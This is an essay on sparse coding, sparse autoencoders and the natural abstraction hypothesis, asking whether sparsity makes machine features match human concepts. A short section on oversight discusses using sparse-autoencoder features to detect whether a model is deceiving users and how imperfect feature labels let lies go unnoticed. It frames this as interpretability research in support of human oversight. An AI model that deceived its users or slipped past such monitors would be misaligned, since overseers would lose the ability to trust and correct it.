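# Does Enforced Sparsity Make Machine Concepts Converge on Human Concepts?

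## What sparsity is and what it would mean for concepts to match

A sparse code describes each input with a few active parts from a large stock. The stock is called the dictionary, and each part is a feature. Neuroscientists use the term "sparse code" for brain activity in which most cells are inactive at any given moment. Machine-learning researchers use it for artificial neural networks, which are programs built from many simple units joined by adjustable connection strengths called weights. In the 1990s, sparse coding of photographs produced filters much like those of cells in the visual cortex, and researchers have hoped ever since that sparsity might lead machines to the concepts people use. They now apply the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A human concept here is any category or property that people use to sort things, even if they have no word for it.

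With a dictionary of eight features, a sparse code for a photograph might be (0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), where only two features are active. A dense code for the same photograph might be (1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1), where all eight are active. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) gives an example closer to brain scale, in which 10 neurons out of 10,000 encode the image of a lion.

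Population sparseness measures how few of the units respond to a single input. Lifetime sparseness measures how few of the inputs a single unit responds to. One formula serves for both, and *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* gives it in the form used by the neuroscientists Vinje and Gallant:

$$S = \frac{1 - (\text{mean of } r)^2 / (\text{mean of } r^2)}{1 - 1/n}$$

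For population sparseness, the $r$ values are the responses of $n$ units to one input, and for lifetime sparseness, the responses of one unit to $n$ inputs. A score of 0 means all responses are equal, and a score of 1 means only one is above zero. The sparse code above scores 0.91 and the dense one 0.18.

Population and lifetime scores can differ. If one unit fires at full strength for every photograph while the other seven never fire, each photograph gets a population score of 1, but the active unit has a lifetime score of 0 and carries no information about which photograph is in view. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* notes that the correlation between the two measures is surprisingly poor for some coding schemes. Work on language models mostly uses a cruder measure, the average number of active features per input, written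 $L_0$.

### Where sparsity can be enforced

Enforced sparsity is sparsity that a designer imposes through a penalty or a hard limit. During training, the designer can impose it on a network's activity, by penalising active units or letting only a fixed number of them fire, or on its weights, so that each unit connects to only a few others. The designer can also leave the trained network unchanged and fit a sparse dictionary to its activity.

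In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the weights sparse. After every training step they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also mildly limited activity, allowing one value in four to be nonzero, so a single model can have more than one kind of enforced sparsity.

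Enforcing sparsity during training changes the network itself, while fitting a dictionary afterwards changes only the description of it. A match between a fitted dictionary and human concepts is therefore harder to interpret, because it could come from the network or from the dictionary. Gao and colleagues raise this worry about earlier work, saying that the mechanisms researchers found with fitted dictionaries may partly reflect the abstractions those researchers chose.

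### Superposition

Researchers use fitted dictionaries because individual neurons are hard to interpret. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Bricken compares it to a stack of transparent sheets, each printed with a different picture, that blur together when you look through them.

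In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in networks small enough to understand fully. They treat a feature as a direction in the space of a network's activity. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. The team gave a two-dimensional network five features of unequal importance and varied how often each was active. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

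The drawback is interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 along each neighbour. The readings along the other two directions are −0.81, which a cutoff at zero removes. A network can also filter out a lone reading of 0.31. Interference becomes a problem when several features are active together and their overlaps add up, which seldom happens when features are rare. If two independent features are each active a tenth of the time, they are active together on one input in a hundred. Large networks have far more room to pack features this way, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

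Sparsity plays two roles. Rare features in the data make superposition useful to the network, and researchers use a sparsity constraint on a dictionary to undo that superposition. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy models generalise to real networks.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

The usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that converts another model's activity into a sparse code and reconstructs the activity from that code. Its input $x$ is a list of numbers representing the activity at one point in the model as it processes one token (a word or piece of a word).

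The encoder comes first. For each feature $i$ it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero (an operation known as ReLU):

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

A feature is therefore either absent or present to some positive degree. The dictionary usually has many more features than $x$ has numbers, which makes it possible to separate features that overlap in $x$.

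The decoder then rebuilds the input. It holds one direction $d_i$ for each feature, scales each direction by how active the feature is, and adds them up with a constant:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

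The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the activations times a number $\lambda$ that the designer picks. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, a feature active at strength 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, so activating it lowers the total only if it removes more than 0.2 of squared error. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a higher $\lambda$ turns off more features but loses information, while a lower one gives better reconstruction but a denser code that is harder to interpret.

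Training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strong features are. Suppose one feature with a direction of length 1 has a true strength $a$. The activation $f$ that minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $a - \lambda/2$, which is too low by $\lambda/2$ even when the SAE has found exactly the right feature.

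Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid the second problem by dropping the penalty, so the loss is just the squared error. Their top-k variant keeps the $k$ highest-scoring features on each input and sets the rest to zero. The designer can then choose the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable $\lambda$. The drawback is that whether a feature fires depends on how high the others score.

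These dictionaries can be huge. Templeton and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, fitted SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features to the model Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. Even dictionaries this large lose a good deal of a model's activity, and a concept could be in the part they miss. The Anthropic SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. When the 2024 team at OpenAI replaced part of GPT-4's activity with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

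Nothing in either loss refers to people. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct its input accurately using few active features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each input its own entry, yet it would have no interesting structure. If SAE features do resemble human concepts, something besides the objective has to explain the resemblance.

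### Four claims that often run together

Suppose an SAE has a feature that fires on text about dogs. Someone who reports that the machine "has the concept of a dog" could mean any of these:

- The feature recurs across training runs. Start again from different random values (a different seed) and it comes back.
- The feature recurs across different models, including ones with another design or another size.
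- The feature corresponds to a human concept.
- An overseer, meaning a person who checks what an AI system represents and intends and corrects it, can rely on the feature.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the next. Features may not recur across runs, as the title of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests, and those that do may not keep the same meaning. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing matched features from two runs has the same effect on a vision model's output, but leaves for later work whether such a feature "keeps its name in the other seed".

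*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) describes the universality hypothesis as the claim that distinct networks trained on comparable data converge on a common set of concepts and circuits. The condition about comparable data matters because two models trained on the same internet text might share concepts for that reason alone.

The natural abstraction hypothesis makes the bolder claim that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. John Wentworth, who developed it, splits it into three parts in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*: complicated systems in the world can be summarised briefly, a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same summaries, and people use those summaries in everyday thought. *Natural Abstractions*, by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, also separates the claim that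 a group of learners agrees from the claim that humans and machine-learning models belong to that group.

Models could agree with one another on a concept that humans don't have. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that humans can understand, but rejected the idea using the example of AlphaFold, the protein-structure program. AlphaFold might discover a chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold and that no chemist at first understands. Every good protein model might find the same structure.

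### How close a match is

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable definition of what it means for a feature to correspond to a human concept. Because researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, the paper treats both concepts and features as sets of inputs. A human concept is the set of inputs people would classify under it, and a feature is the set of inputs on which it is active. A group of features can stand in for a single feature, in which case it counts as active only when all its members are. Learning a concept then means aligning the two sets, and the paper distinguishes three strengths of alignment.

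Picture the photo album on a phone, full of dogs, cats and beaches, and a feature that might mean "dog".

Detection requires the feature to be active on every dog photo. This requirement is weak, because a feature that is active on every photo in the album also meets it.

Separation requires the feature to be active on every dog photo and on none of the others. This is what most people would mean by a match, but it tests the feature only on the photos in the album. If every dog there wears a collar and no cat does, a feature for "furry animal with a collar" separates the dogs perfectly.

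Approximation measures how closely the feature fits the concept across all possible inputs, allowing a stated amount of error. It therefore also counts mistakes on inputs outside the album, such as the collared cat, the stray dog and the wolf. The standards on this scale are not strictly ordered, because approximation can weight inputs differently from separation. A feature with a small approximation error may still sort the album badly.

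Most real features match a concept only partly, and the scale helps show which part is missing. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues generated simple text patterns to describe what their features respond to. One feature fired in 97% of the cases that fitted its pattern, but the pattern covered only 56% of the feature's firings. If the pattern is the concept, the feature nearly detects it but is far from separating it.

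Templeton and colleagues have strong evidence that the Golden Gate Bridge is present when their feature for it fires strongly. They had another model rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations, and the strong ones all fitted the label. They found it harder to measure the converse, whether the feature fires whenever the bridge is present, which is what detection requires.

### Why oversight depends on the answer

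An overseer who uses an SAE relies on its feature labels. Bricken lists things people would like to learn this way, such as whether a model is telling users what it believes or only what they want to hear. Suppose an SAE has a feature labelled "deception". If the feature fails at detection, some lies go unnoticed, and if it fails at separation, the overseer investigates harmless text. If the fit is loose outside the test data, the label may be wrong in the unfamiliar situations where someone needs it. Even a perfect fit would not settle whether the model is lying, because, as Templeton and colleagues warn, knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. How much of this better tools can fix depends on whether the model has the human concept in the first place. Erik and colleagues argue that interpretability is much more likely to succeed if AI systems have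 simple internal versions of many human concepts, and that otherwise researchers may want to put more effort into making AI systems use human concepts.

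## The view that sparsity uncovers structure every learner shares

The simplest reason to expect a machine to have human concepts is that people and machines learn about the same world. On this view, any scene or sentence contains only a few of a huge number of possible causes, such as an edge, a face or a change of subject. A learner that has to describe each input with few active parts does best when those parts represent the causes. If people's concepts follow the same causes, the machine's concepts will match them without anyone designing them to. Neuroscientists worked out the link between sparse descriptions and causes for vision decades before anyone applied it to language models.

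### Economy of impulses

The physiologist Horace Barlow proposed in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961) that the relay stations between the sense organs and the brain recode messages to reduce redundancy, meaning channel capacity that the message leaves unused, while losing comparatively little information. In his scheme, the relays keep the number of nerve impulses low by giving common inputs outputs with few impulses or none, and reserving outputs with many impulses for rare inputs.

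Barlow's smallest example has two nerve fibres, A and B, entering a relay and two more, X and Y, leaving it. In any short interval a fibre either fires or stays silent, so there are four possible inputs and four outputs. Suppose that in 1,000 intervals neither input fibre fires 900 times, both fire 58 times, A fires alone 40 times and B fires alone twice. The code that uses the fewest impulses represents the most common input with silence and the rarest, B alone, with an impulse on both output fibres. The other two inputs get one impulse each. The input fibres use 158 impulses, and the output fibres carry the same information with 102.

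If A alone triggers X, and A and B together trigger Y, then X now fires exactly when A and B differ. X came to detect this difference because of how often the input patterns occur, without anyone designing the relay to do so. Barlow predicted that real sensory cells would likewise respond to complex features of the input, including ones that are not physically simple.

In the late nineteenth century, Ernst Mach and Karl Pearson argued that concepts and laws of nature bring order to experience and so achieve "economy of thought". Barlow took this to be the same idea as reducing redundancy. He also speculated that at the highest level of the brain a handful of active cells, perhaps only one, might represent everything a person is sensing at a given instant. A skilled writer can evoke a complex scene with about four words a second from a vocabulary of 10,000, or at most 53 bits per second. One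 impulse every tenth of a second, from any of a million cells, could carry up to 199 bits per second, with each cell firing about once a day.

In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow turned this into the doctrine that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word stands for. The theory has therefore linked sensory codes to something like human concepts from the start, although Barlow called these claims speculative.

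Barlow later withdrew part of the theory. In humans, about 2 million optic nerve fibres supply roughly a billion neurons in the primary visual cortex alone, which seems inconsistent with a brain that compresses its messages into fewer units. *Redundancy reduction revisited* (Barlow, 2001) dropped the idea that the brain economises on neurons but kept the idea that it economises on *active* neurons, now because this helps with learning. To learn what predicts food or danger, an animal has to estimate how often things happen, and counting is easiest when some unit is active only for the thing being counted. In a dense code, every unit also fires for other things, which distorts the count. In the simplest model Barlow described, reliable counts for 1,000 different inputs need about 1,000 units, although 10 are enough to tell the inputs apart.

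This argument supports the shared-structure view better than the argument about saving impulses, because it applies to any learner that has to work out which things go together. It supports sparse codes in general more than it supports the extreme version, in which cells fire once a day. Barlow found no convincing evidence that the cortex has a large reserve of neurons that are hardly ever active.

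### Field's conjecture about natural images

Whether a code is economical depends on what it describes. In *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, Field (1987) took six photographs of scenery in England and Greece, without buildings or roads, and passed them through model filters. Each filter responded to light and dark at one place, angle and scale. Field varied how selective the filters were but kept their total number equal to the number of pixels (65,536 in one example), so no code had an advantage in size.

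Filters tuned like the simple cells of the visual cortex represented natural scenes efficiently, concentrating the information in a subset of the filters. Field pointed out that the same filters would be inefficient for many other kinds of image, so the result depends on what natural scenes are like. Field also acknowledged that six photographs could not prove the point.

Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, distinguished compact coding from sparse distributed coding, two goals that researchers had tended to merge. A compact code uses as few units as possible for a given accuracy. Principal components analysis (PCA) produces compact codes by finding the directions along which the data vary most. A sparse distributed code keeps many units and uses them all equally across many images, but each unit is unlikely to respond to any single image.

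To tell the two apart, Field used kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a unit usually stays near zero but occasionally responds strongly. In 55 calibrated natural scenes, kurtosis peaked when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. Field conjectured that natural images have sparse structure, meaning that a few descriptors from a large set are enough to describe any one image, and that the visual system exploits this.

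Olshausen explains in tutorial slides that a sparse code also avoids the weaknesses of dense and local codes. With 100 units that are each on or off, a dense code can distinguish 2<sup>100</sup> inputs but is difficult to read. A local code, with one unit per input, is easy to read but can distinguish only 100 inputs. A sparse code with three of the 100 units active can distinguish 161,700 inputs and is still easy to read.

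Field had started with filters like those in the cortex and found that they gave sparse responses, but many quite different filters could have given equally sparse ones. To rule that out, someone had to optimize only for sparsity, without choosing any filters in advance, and see which filters emerged.

### The Olshausen and Field experiment

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, did this. They treated an image patch $I$ as a weighted sum of basis functions, each of which is a small pattern of light and dark:

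$$I(x,y) \approx \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The basis functions $\phi_i$ are the dictionary, and the coefficients $a_i$ give the degree to which each is active, which here can be negative. Learning means making the following cost as small as possible:

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, with $\sigma$ as a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried $\log(1+x^2)$, $|x|$ and $-e^{-x^2}$ for $S(x)$ and got similar results with all three. A sparse autoencoder's loss also combines reconstruction error with a penalty on activity.

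The penalty has to be lower for one strong coefficient than for two middling ones. For example, the activities (2, 0) and (1.41, 1.41) have the same length, but the first lies on one axis and the second is spread across both. With $S(x) = \log(1+x^2)$ and $\sigma = 1$, the penalty is log 5, or 1.61, for the first and 2 log 3, or 2.20, for the second. With the absolute value, the penalties are 2 and 2.83. All three versions behave this way because each rises more and more slowly as $x^2$ grows, so the same increase in $x^2$ adds less to the penalty when a coefficient is already large than when it is near zero.

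Olshausen and Field also interpreted the penalty statistically, as the negative logarithm of a prior probability, which describes how likely each level of activity is before anyone sees the image. The logarithmic version of the penalty corresponds to a Cauchy distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Adding the penalties across coefficients treats the coefficients as independent. The method therefore assumes that causes are mostly absent and occur independently. It can identify those causes, but it doesn't test that assumption.

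Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the basis functions stay fixed and the program finds the best coefficients for the patch in front of it, by letting each one change at the rate

$$\dot a_i = b_i - \sum_j C_{ij}\,a_j - \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\,S'\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

until it settles. Here $b_i$ measures how well function $i$ matches the patch, and $C_{ij}$ measures how much functions $i$ and $j$ overlap. A function that matches the patch becomes active, active functions suppress those that overlap with them, and the last term pulls everything towards zero. When two functions could explain the same edge, this competition leaves the work to the better one.

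In the second step the coefficients stay fixed and the functions change:

$$\Delta\phi_i = \eta\,\big\langle a_i\,(I - \hat I)\big\rangle$$

The difference $I - \hat I$ is the part of $I$ that the current reconstruction $\hat I$ misses. Each function moves slightly towards this missing part in proportion to its activity, averaged over many patches, and $\eta$ sets the size of the move. Functions that often help describe a recurring pattern gradually come to resemble it.

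Olshausen and Field first tested the method on artificial images whose ingredients they knew. They made one set from scattered single pixels, one from gratings (regular stripes that fill the patch) and one from Gabor patches (short striped blobs that fade at the edges and can overlap). From random starting points, the method recovered the ingredients of all three sets. These tests are the most direct evidence that a sparse learner finds the real causes of its data, since photographs have no known list of causes to check the results against. They also show that the method has no built-in bias toward edges, because it learned stripes when the images contained stripes.

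For the main experiment, Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. They filtered the images to even out the strength of coarse and fine detail, then cut out patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The program started with 192 basis functions set to random values and updated them after every 100 patches. The functions settled after about 4,000 updates, or about 400,000 patches.

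Nearly all of the 192 functions had become small patterns with a definite position, angle and scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. A receptive field is the pattern of light and dark to which a unit responds. Olshausen and Field mapped the model units' receptive fields as a physiologist might, by showing spots at every position. Together the functions covered the full range of positions, angles and scales. Earlier attempts to learn such filters from natural images had not produced a complete set with all of these properties.

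The learned functions' measurements were close to those of simple cells in the cortex. Their bandwidth averaged 1.1 octaves, against about 1.5 for simple cells. An octave is a doubling, so the finest detail a typical learned function responded to was about 2.1 times as fine as the coarsest, compared with about 2.8 times for a simple cell. The learned functions were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while simple cells are about twice as long as they are wide. Both measures varied a good deal between functions, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and Olshausen and Field called the match reasonable.

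The code also became sparser. Kurtosis rose from 7 before training to 20 afterwards, and entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the coefficients are, fell from 4.6 bits to 4.0, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. The same penalty applied before and after training, so the starting kurtosis of 7 already includes the sparsity the penalty produces with random functions, and the rise to 20 came from functions that fit the images better.

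The sparsity penalty mattered, because PCA did not find the structure that sparse coding found in the same kind of images. The components that Olshausen and Field computed with PCA from natural scenes spread over the whole patch and mostly looked nothing like receptive fields. Phase-scrambled images, which keep the strength of each scale but lose edges and objects, gave components that looked identical. PCA uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, and an edge is a relation among many pixels at once.

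Olshausen and Field concluded that two goals, preserving information and keeping the code sparse, are enough to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. Other goals might also be enough, and rival explanations of the match propose some. The model also left out other properties of simple cells, such as their preference for a direction of movement, and did not cover the more complex cells further along the visual pathway. Olshausen and Field asked whether the remaining statistical structure of images might explain those too, and the step from edges to objects depends on the answer.

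A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examines dictionaries that have more functions than the input has dimensions. These functions overlap, and a sparse code uses only the ones it needs, so a unit's response depends on which other functions are available as well as on the image. The paper suggests that this could explain the mild departures from simple filtering that physiologists see in real simple cells.

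If the structure belongs to the world, sparse codes should appear in many learners besides the visual cortex. Olshausen's slides list evidence for sparse coding in the insect brain, the song system of the zebra finch, the auditory cortex of the mouse and the motor cortex of the rabbit, as well as in monkeys and humans. The review *Sparse coding of sensory inputs* (Olshausen and Field, 2004) suggests that sparse coding may increase memory capacity, make structure explicit, make the code easier for later stages of processing to read, and save energy. The energy saving complicates the argument a little, because an animal could have a sparse code for that reason alone, whatever the world's causes are like.

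The commentary *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning* takes the idea furthest, arguing that learning almost any task from natural inputs leads almost inevitably to sparse representations. It points to early image-recognition networks, whose filters look like those of sparse coding although their training did not enforce sparsity. This supports the claim that all learners share the structure, but weakens the claim that *enforced* sparsity reveals it. The view that the data produces the match builds on the same observation.

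### From edges to words

*Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, traces them to work from 2011 and 2014 that trained them directly on images, including handwritten digits, and found features such as edges. Later work on language models used the same method but trained the autoencoders on a model's internal activity instead of pixels.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, framed their task as Olshausen and Field had. They assumed that each pattern of activity is a sum of a few unknown features and tried to recover those features, mainly from two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from text that activated it, then use the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. The score is the correlation between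 predicted and actual activity.

On this measure, the sparse features scored higher than single neurons, random directions, PCA and the related independent component analysis (ICA). Their advantage was large in the early layers, but they no longer beat ICA by layer 4, and the advantage was very small in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the scoring method ignores. The scores were also modest. Among the first five features in one dictionary, one for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one for actions scored −0.11, which means its description was useless.

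A second test gives stronger evidence because it isolates the effect of sparsity. The model is given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues also ran the prompt with Vanessa in Bob's place, copied some of the feature activations from that run into the original one, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those of the Vanessa run. Matching those predictions equally closely took fewer and smaller changes with sparse features than with PCA. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. So the penalty helped to find the parts that the model uses for the task, at least for this behaviour. However, stronger penalties also made the reconstruction worse and limited how close the edits could get.

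The parts a model uses are not necessarily human concepts. In one case study, Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the probability the model assigns to a following "s". The feature is easy to understand, but it doesn't fire on all apostrophes. Other features cover those in words like "we'll" and those in words like "don't", so the model divides apostrophes more finely than most people would.

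In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained a sparse autoencoder on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activity to split this activity into 4,096 features, and they argued that a person can make sense of the typical feature. Features for Arabic script and DNA sequences were among the clearest.

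They expected this to work because of a wider form of Field's conjecture, that many of the hidden variables behind natural data are sparse. They left open whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description, but took the recurrence of features across models as a sign that the features exist beyond any one model. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal* (2024) reports similar evidence. It pairs features from different language models by how closely their activity correlates, then compares how the features in each model relate to one another, and finds significant similarity. But these models were trained on much the same text, so the similarity may come from the data.

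The results on Claude 3 Sonnet come closest to Barlow's word-like cells. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond to the same thing in several languages. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the team fitted the dictionary to text alone. Another feature responds to both insecure computer code and general discussion of security flaws. A feature that followed surface patterns, such as a string of letters, could not recognize the bridge in an English sentence, a Japanese sentence and a photograph. Templeton and colleagues chose the examples they studied in detail for their simple interpretations, so these show that a sparse dictionary can contain such features, but not how common they are.

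### The natural abstraction hypothesis

None of this explains why the causes a sparse learner finds should be the ones people have concepts for, but the natural abstraction hypothesis offers an explanation. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth calls its three parts abstractability, convergence and human-compatibility.

Abstractability is a claim about physics. For most systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. If $X$ is the full state of the system and $f(X)$ the summary, then for anything distant,

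$$P(\text{distant thing} \mid X) = P(\text{distant thing} \mid f(X))$$

Once you know the summary, the remaining details tell you nothing more. One of Wentworth's examples is a gear, which contains a huge number of atoms but affects the rest of a machine only through its angle of rotation. Another is a box of perfectly elastic bouncing balls. Chaos amplifies the smallest uncertainty about the balls' positions until those positions are useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box remain useful, and these are the quantities in the ideal gas law.

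The argument for convergence is that a mind mostly deals with things at a distance, so only the summary of them reaches it. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, this implies that aliens of about our size on a planet like ours would arrive at Newton's laws of motion. Wentworth regards convergence as the most mathematical of the three claims and hopes for theorems about which abstractions a given learner acquires in given surroundings.

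AISafety.info offers an indirect argument for human-compatibility, the claim that people think in these same summaries. People can convey an idea, such as what a rock is, in a few words rather than a terabyte of data. This is easier to explain if speaker and listener already divide the world in nearly the same way. But both are human, with similar brains and lives, so the argument is weaker evidence about machines.

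The best general evidence is that science works. Billions of variables could affect the speed of a sled on a slope, yet controlling about a dozen is enough to get the same speed every time. In a set of slides, Wentworth argues that short summaries must exist fairly often for science to work as it does. This supports abstractability well but human-compatibility less well, because people rode sleds long before anyone had a concept of the coefficient of friction. There may be other natural summaries that people can learn but have not yet thought of.

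When Wentworth set out the project in 2021, the tools to test the hypothesis did not exist. Wentworth wanted to build a program that could examine any environment and report the summaries, or abstractions, in it, so that researchers could check whether people recognise them. According to AISafety.info, the few comparisons so far among humans, some animals and AI systems are consistent with the hypothesis, but the hypothesis still lacks a good technical definition.

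The hypothesis is not about sparsity, and a short summary differs from a sparse code. The gas in the box has three summary numbers, and all three always apply. Both ideas apply when there are many systems, each with its own short summary, and only a few are present at once. A street scene might contain a dog, a bicycle and a bridge, but none of thousands of other possible things. The full set of summaries is then very large, but only a few are needed for any one scene, which matches the assumption built into a sparse learner.

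### The argument in premises

1. At any moment, only a few of the world's many possible causes are active in what a learner takes in. Field's measurements support this for photographs of scenery. For language it is still mostly a hypothesis, which Bricken and colleagues adopt because the examples they know of look sparse.

2. A learner that has to describe its input with few active parts recovers those causes. Olshausen and Field showed this for artificial images whose causes they knew, and mathematicians have proved that recovery is possible under certain conditions. In photographs and language models there is no list of true causes to compare with.

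3. Human concepts track the same causes. This is what human-compatibility adds, and it has the least direct evidence. The match between learned filters and simple cells does not reach it, because edge detectors in the visual cortex are not concepts that people use to sort things.

4. Therefore the features of a sparse learner and the concepts of people agree.

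## The view that the data produces the match

A learner could find the causes behind its inputs without enforced sparsity. People and machines take in many of the same scenes and sentences and face some of the same tasks, and this alone might make their concepts agree. Sparsity would then be one of several ways to learn regularities already in the data. The best evidence for this view comes from small patches of photographs, because researchers have applied many different learning rules to them since Olshausen and Field's 1996 experiment and compared the resulting filters.

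### One learning rule behind many models

Sparse coding is not the only model that produces filters like those of simple cells. ICA does so too, and so do simulations of how real synapses change. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, showed that these models share one learning rule. In Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger when the input and the receiving cell are active together. The general form is

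$$\Delta w \propto x\, f(w \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w$ is the list of connection strengths, and $w \cdot x$ is the total drive the cell receives. The curve $f$ combines how strongly the cell fires for a given drive with how much its connections change for a given amount of firing. The learning is nonlinear when $f$ is not a straight line.

Sparse coding fits this form. For a single unit with input $x$, weights $w$ and activity $y$, reducing the reconstruction error changes the weights in proportion to $xy - wy^2$. The $wy^2$ term only stops the weights from growing without limit, so $xy$ determines the shape of the receptive field. The sparsity penalty affects learning only through the value of $y$. An absolute-value penalty, for instance, holds $y$ at zero until the drive passes a threshold, after which $y$ rises linearly. But a neuron with an ordinary firing threshold has the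 same kind of response curve without a penalty. ICA reaches the same rule with a cell that responds linearly and connections that change nonlinearly.

Brito and Gerstner then asked how much the choice of curve matters. They whitened patches of natural images, which removes the correlations between pairs of pixels and makes the variance equal in every direction. They used five curves to score a random pattern, an edge stretching across the whole patch and a small local edge. The local edge scored highest under all five. They also ran the learning with ten curves, and seven of them produced small oriented edges. A single unit could learn such an edge, so the result requires neither an overcomplete dictionary nor a limit on how many units are active together.

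PCA fails at this because its $f$ is a straight line. A linear rule finds the direction in which the drive varies most. Whitening makes the variance equal in all directions, so no direction meets that criterion better than another. Without whitening, the rule gives the patterns with the most variance, which in photographs are the patch-wide components that Olshausen and Field found.

A curved rule can separate directions that have the same variance, which a linear rule cannot do. Suppose the drive along direction A is always +1 or −1, while the drive along direction B is zero nine times out of ten and about +3.16 or −3.16 otherwise. Both have a variance of 1, but the curve $f(u) = u^3$ favours directions with a high average fourth power, which is 1 for A and 10 for B. Local edges in photographs behave like B, because most patches don't contain a given edge but the response is strong when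 one does.

So the learning rule still needs the right kind of curve, but Brito and Gerstner estimate that about half of all possible curves would work. The other half select for the opposite, and when they reversed the sign of their seven successful curves, they got random patterns. The units also need to compete, because single units mostly learned horizontal or vertical edges. The filters spread over other angles and positions only when the units inhibited one another.

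What the network learns also depends on how the images are whitened. When Brito and Gerstner used the filter from the original sparse coding studies, which whitens images only approximately, small networks learned patterns that covered most of the patch. Networks with 1,000 competing units learned smaller patterns. An overcomplete dictionary is therefore useful for approximately whitened images, though unnecessary when whitening is complete.

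A defender of sparse coding could reply that preferring B to A is a preference for sparsity, because B has high lifetime sparseness. Brito and Gerstner largely agree. They distinguish long-tailed responses in a single unit from having few units active at once, and claim only that learning simple-cell filters does not require few active units. On their account, photographs contain sparse structure, and many learners will find it without a designer enforcing sparsity across the population of units.

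Image-recognition networks support this view, because their first layers develop such filters without enforced sparsity. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) examines where local filters come from in such cases. The researchers trained a small network to distinguish artificial signals with short-range correlations from signals with long-range ones. Following earlier work by Ingrosso and Goldt, they changed the signals but not the network. The learned weights stayed spread over the whole input when the signal values followed a bell curve, but became confined to a small region when nearly all values were at one of two extremes.

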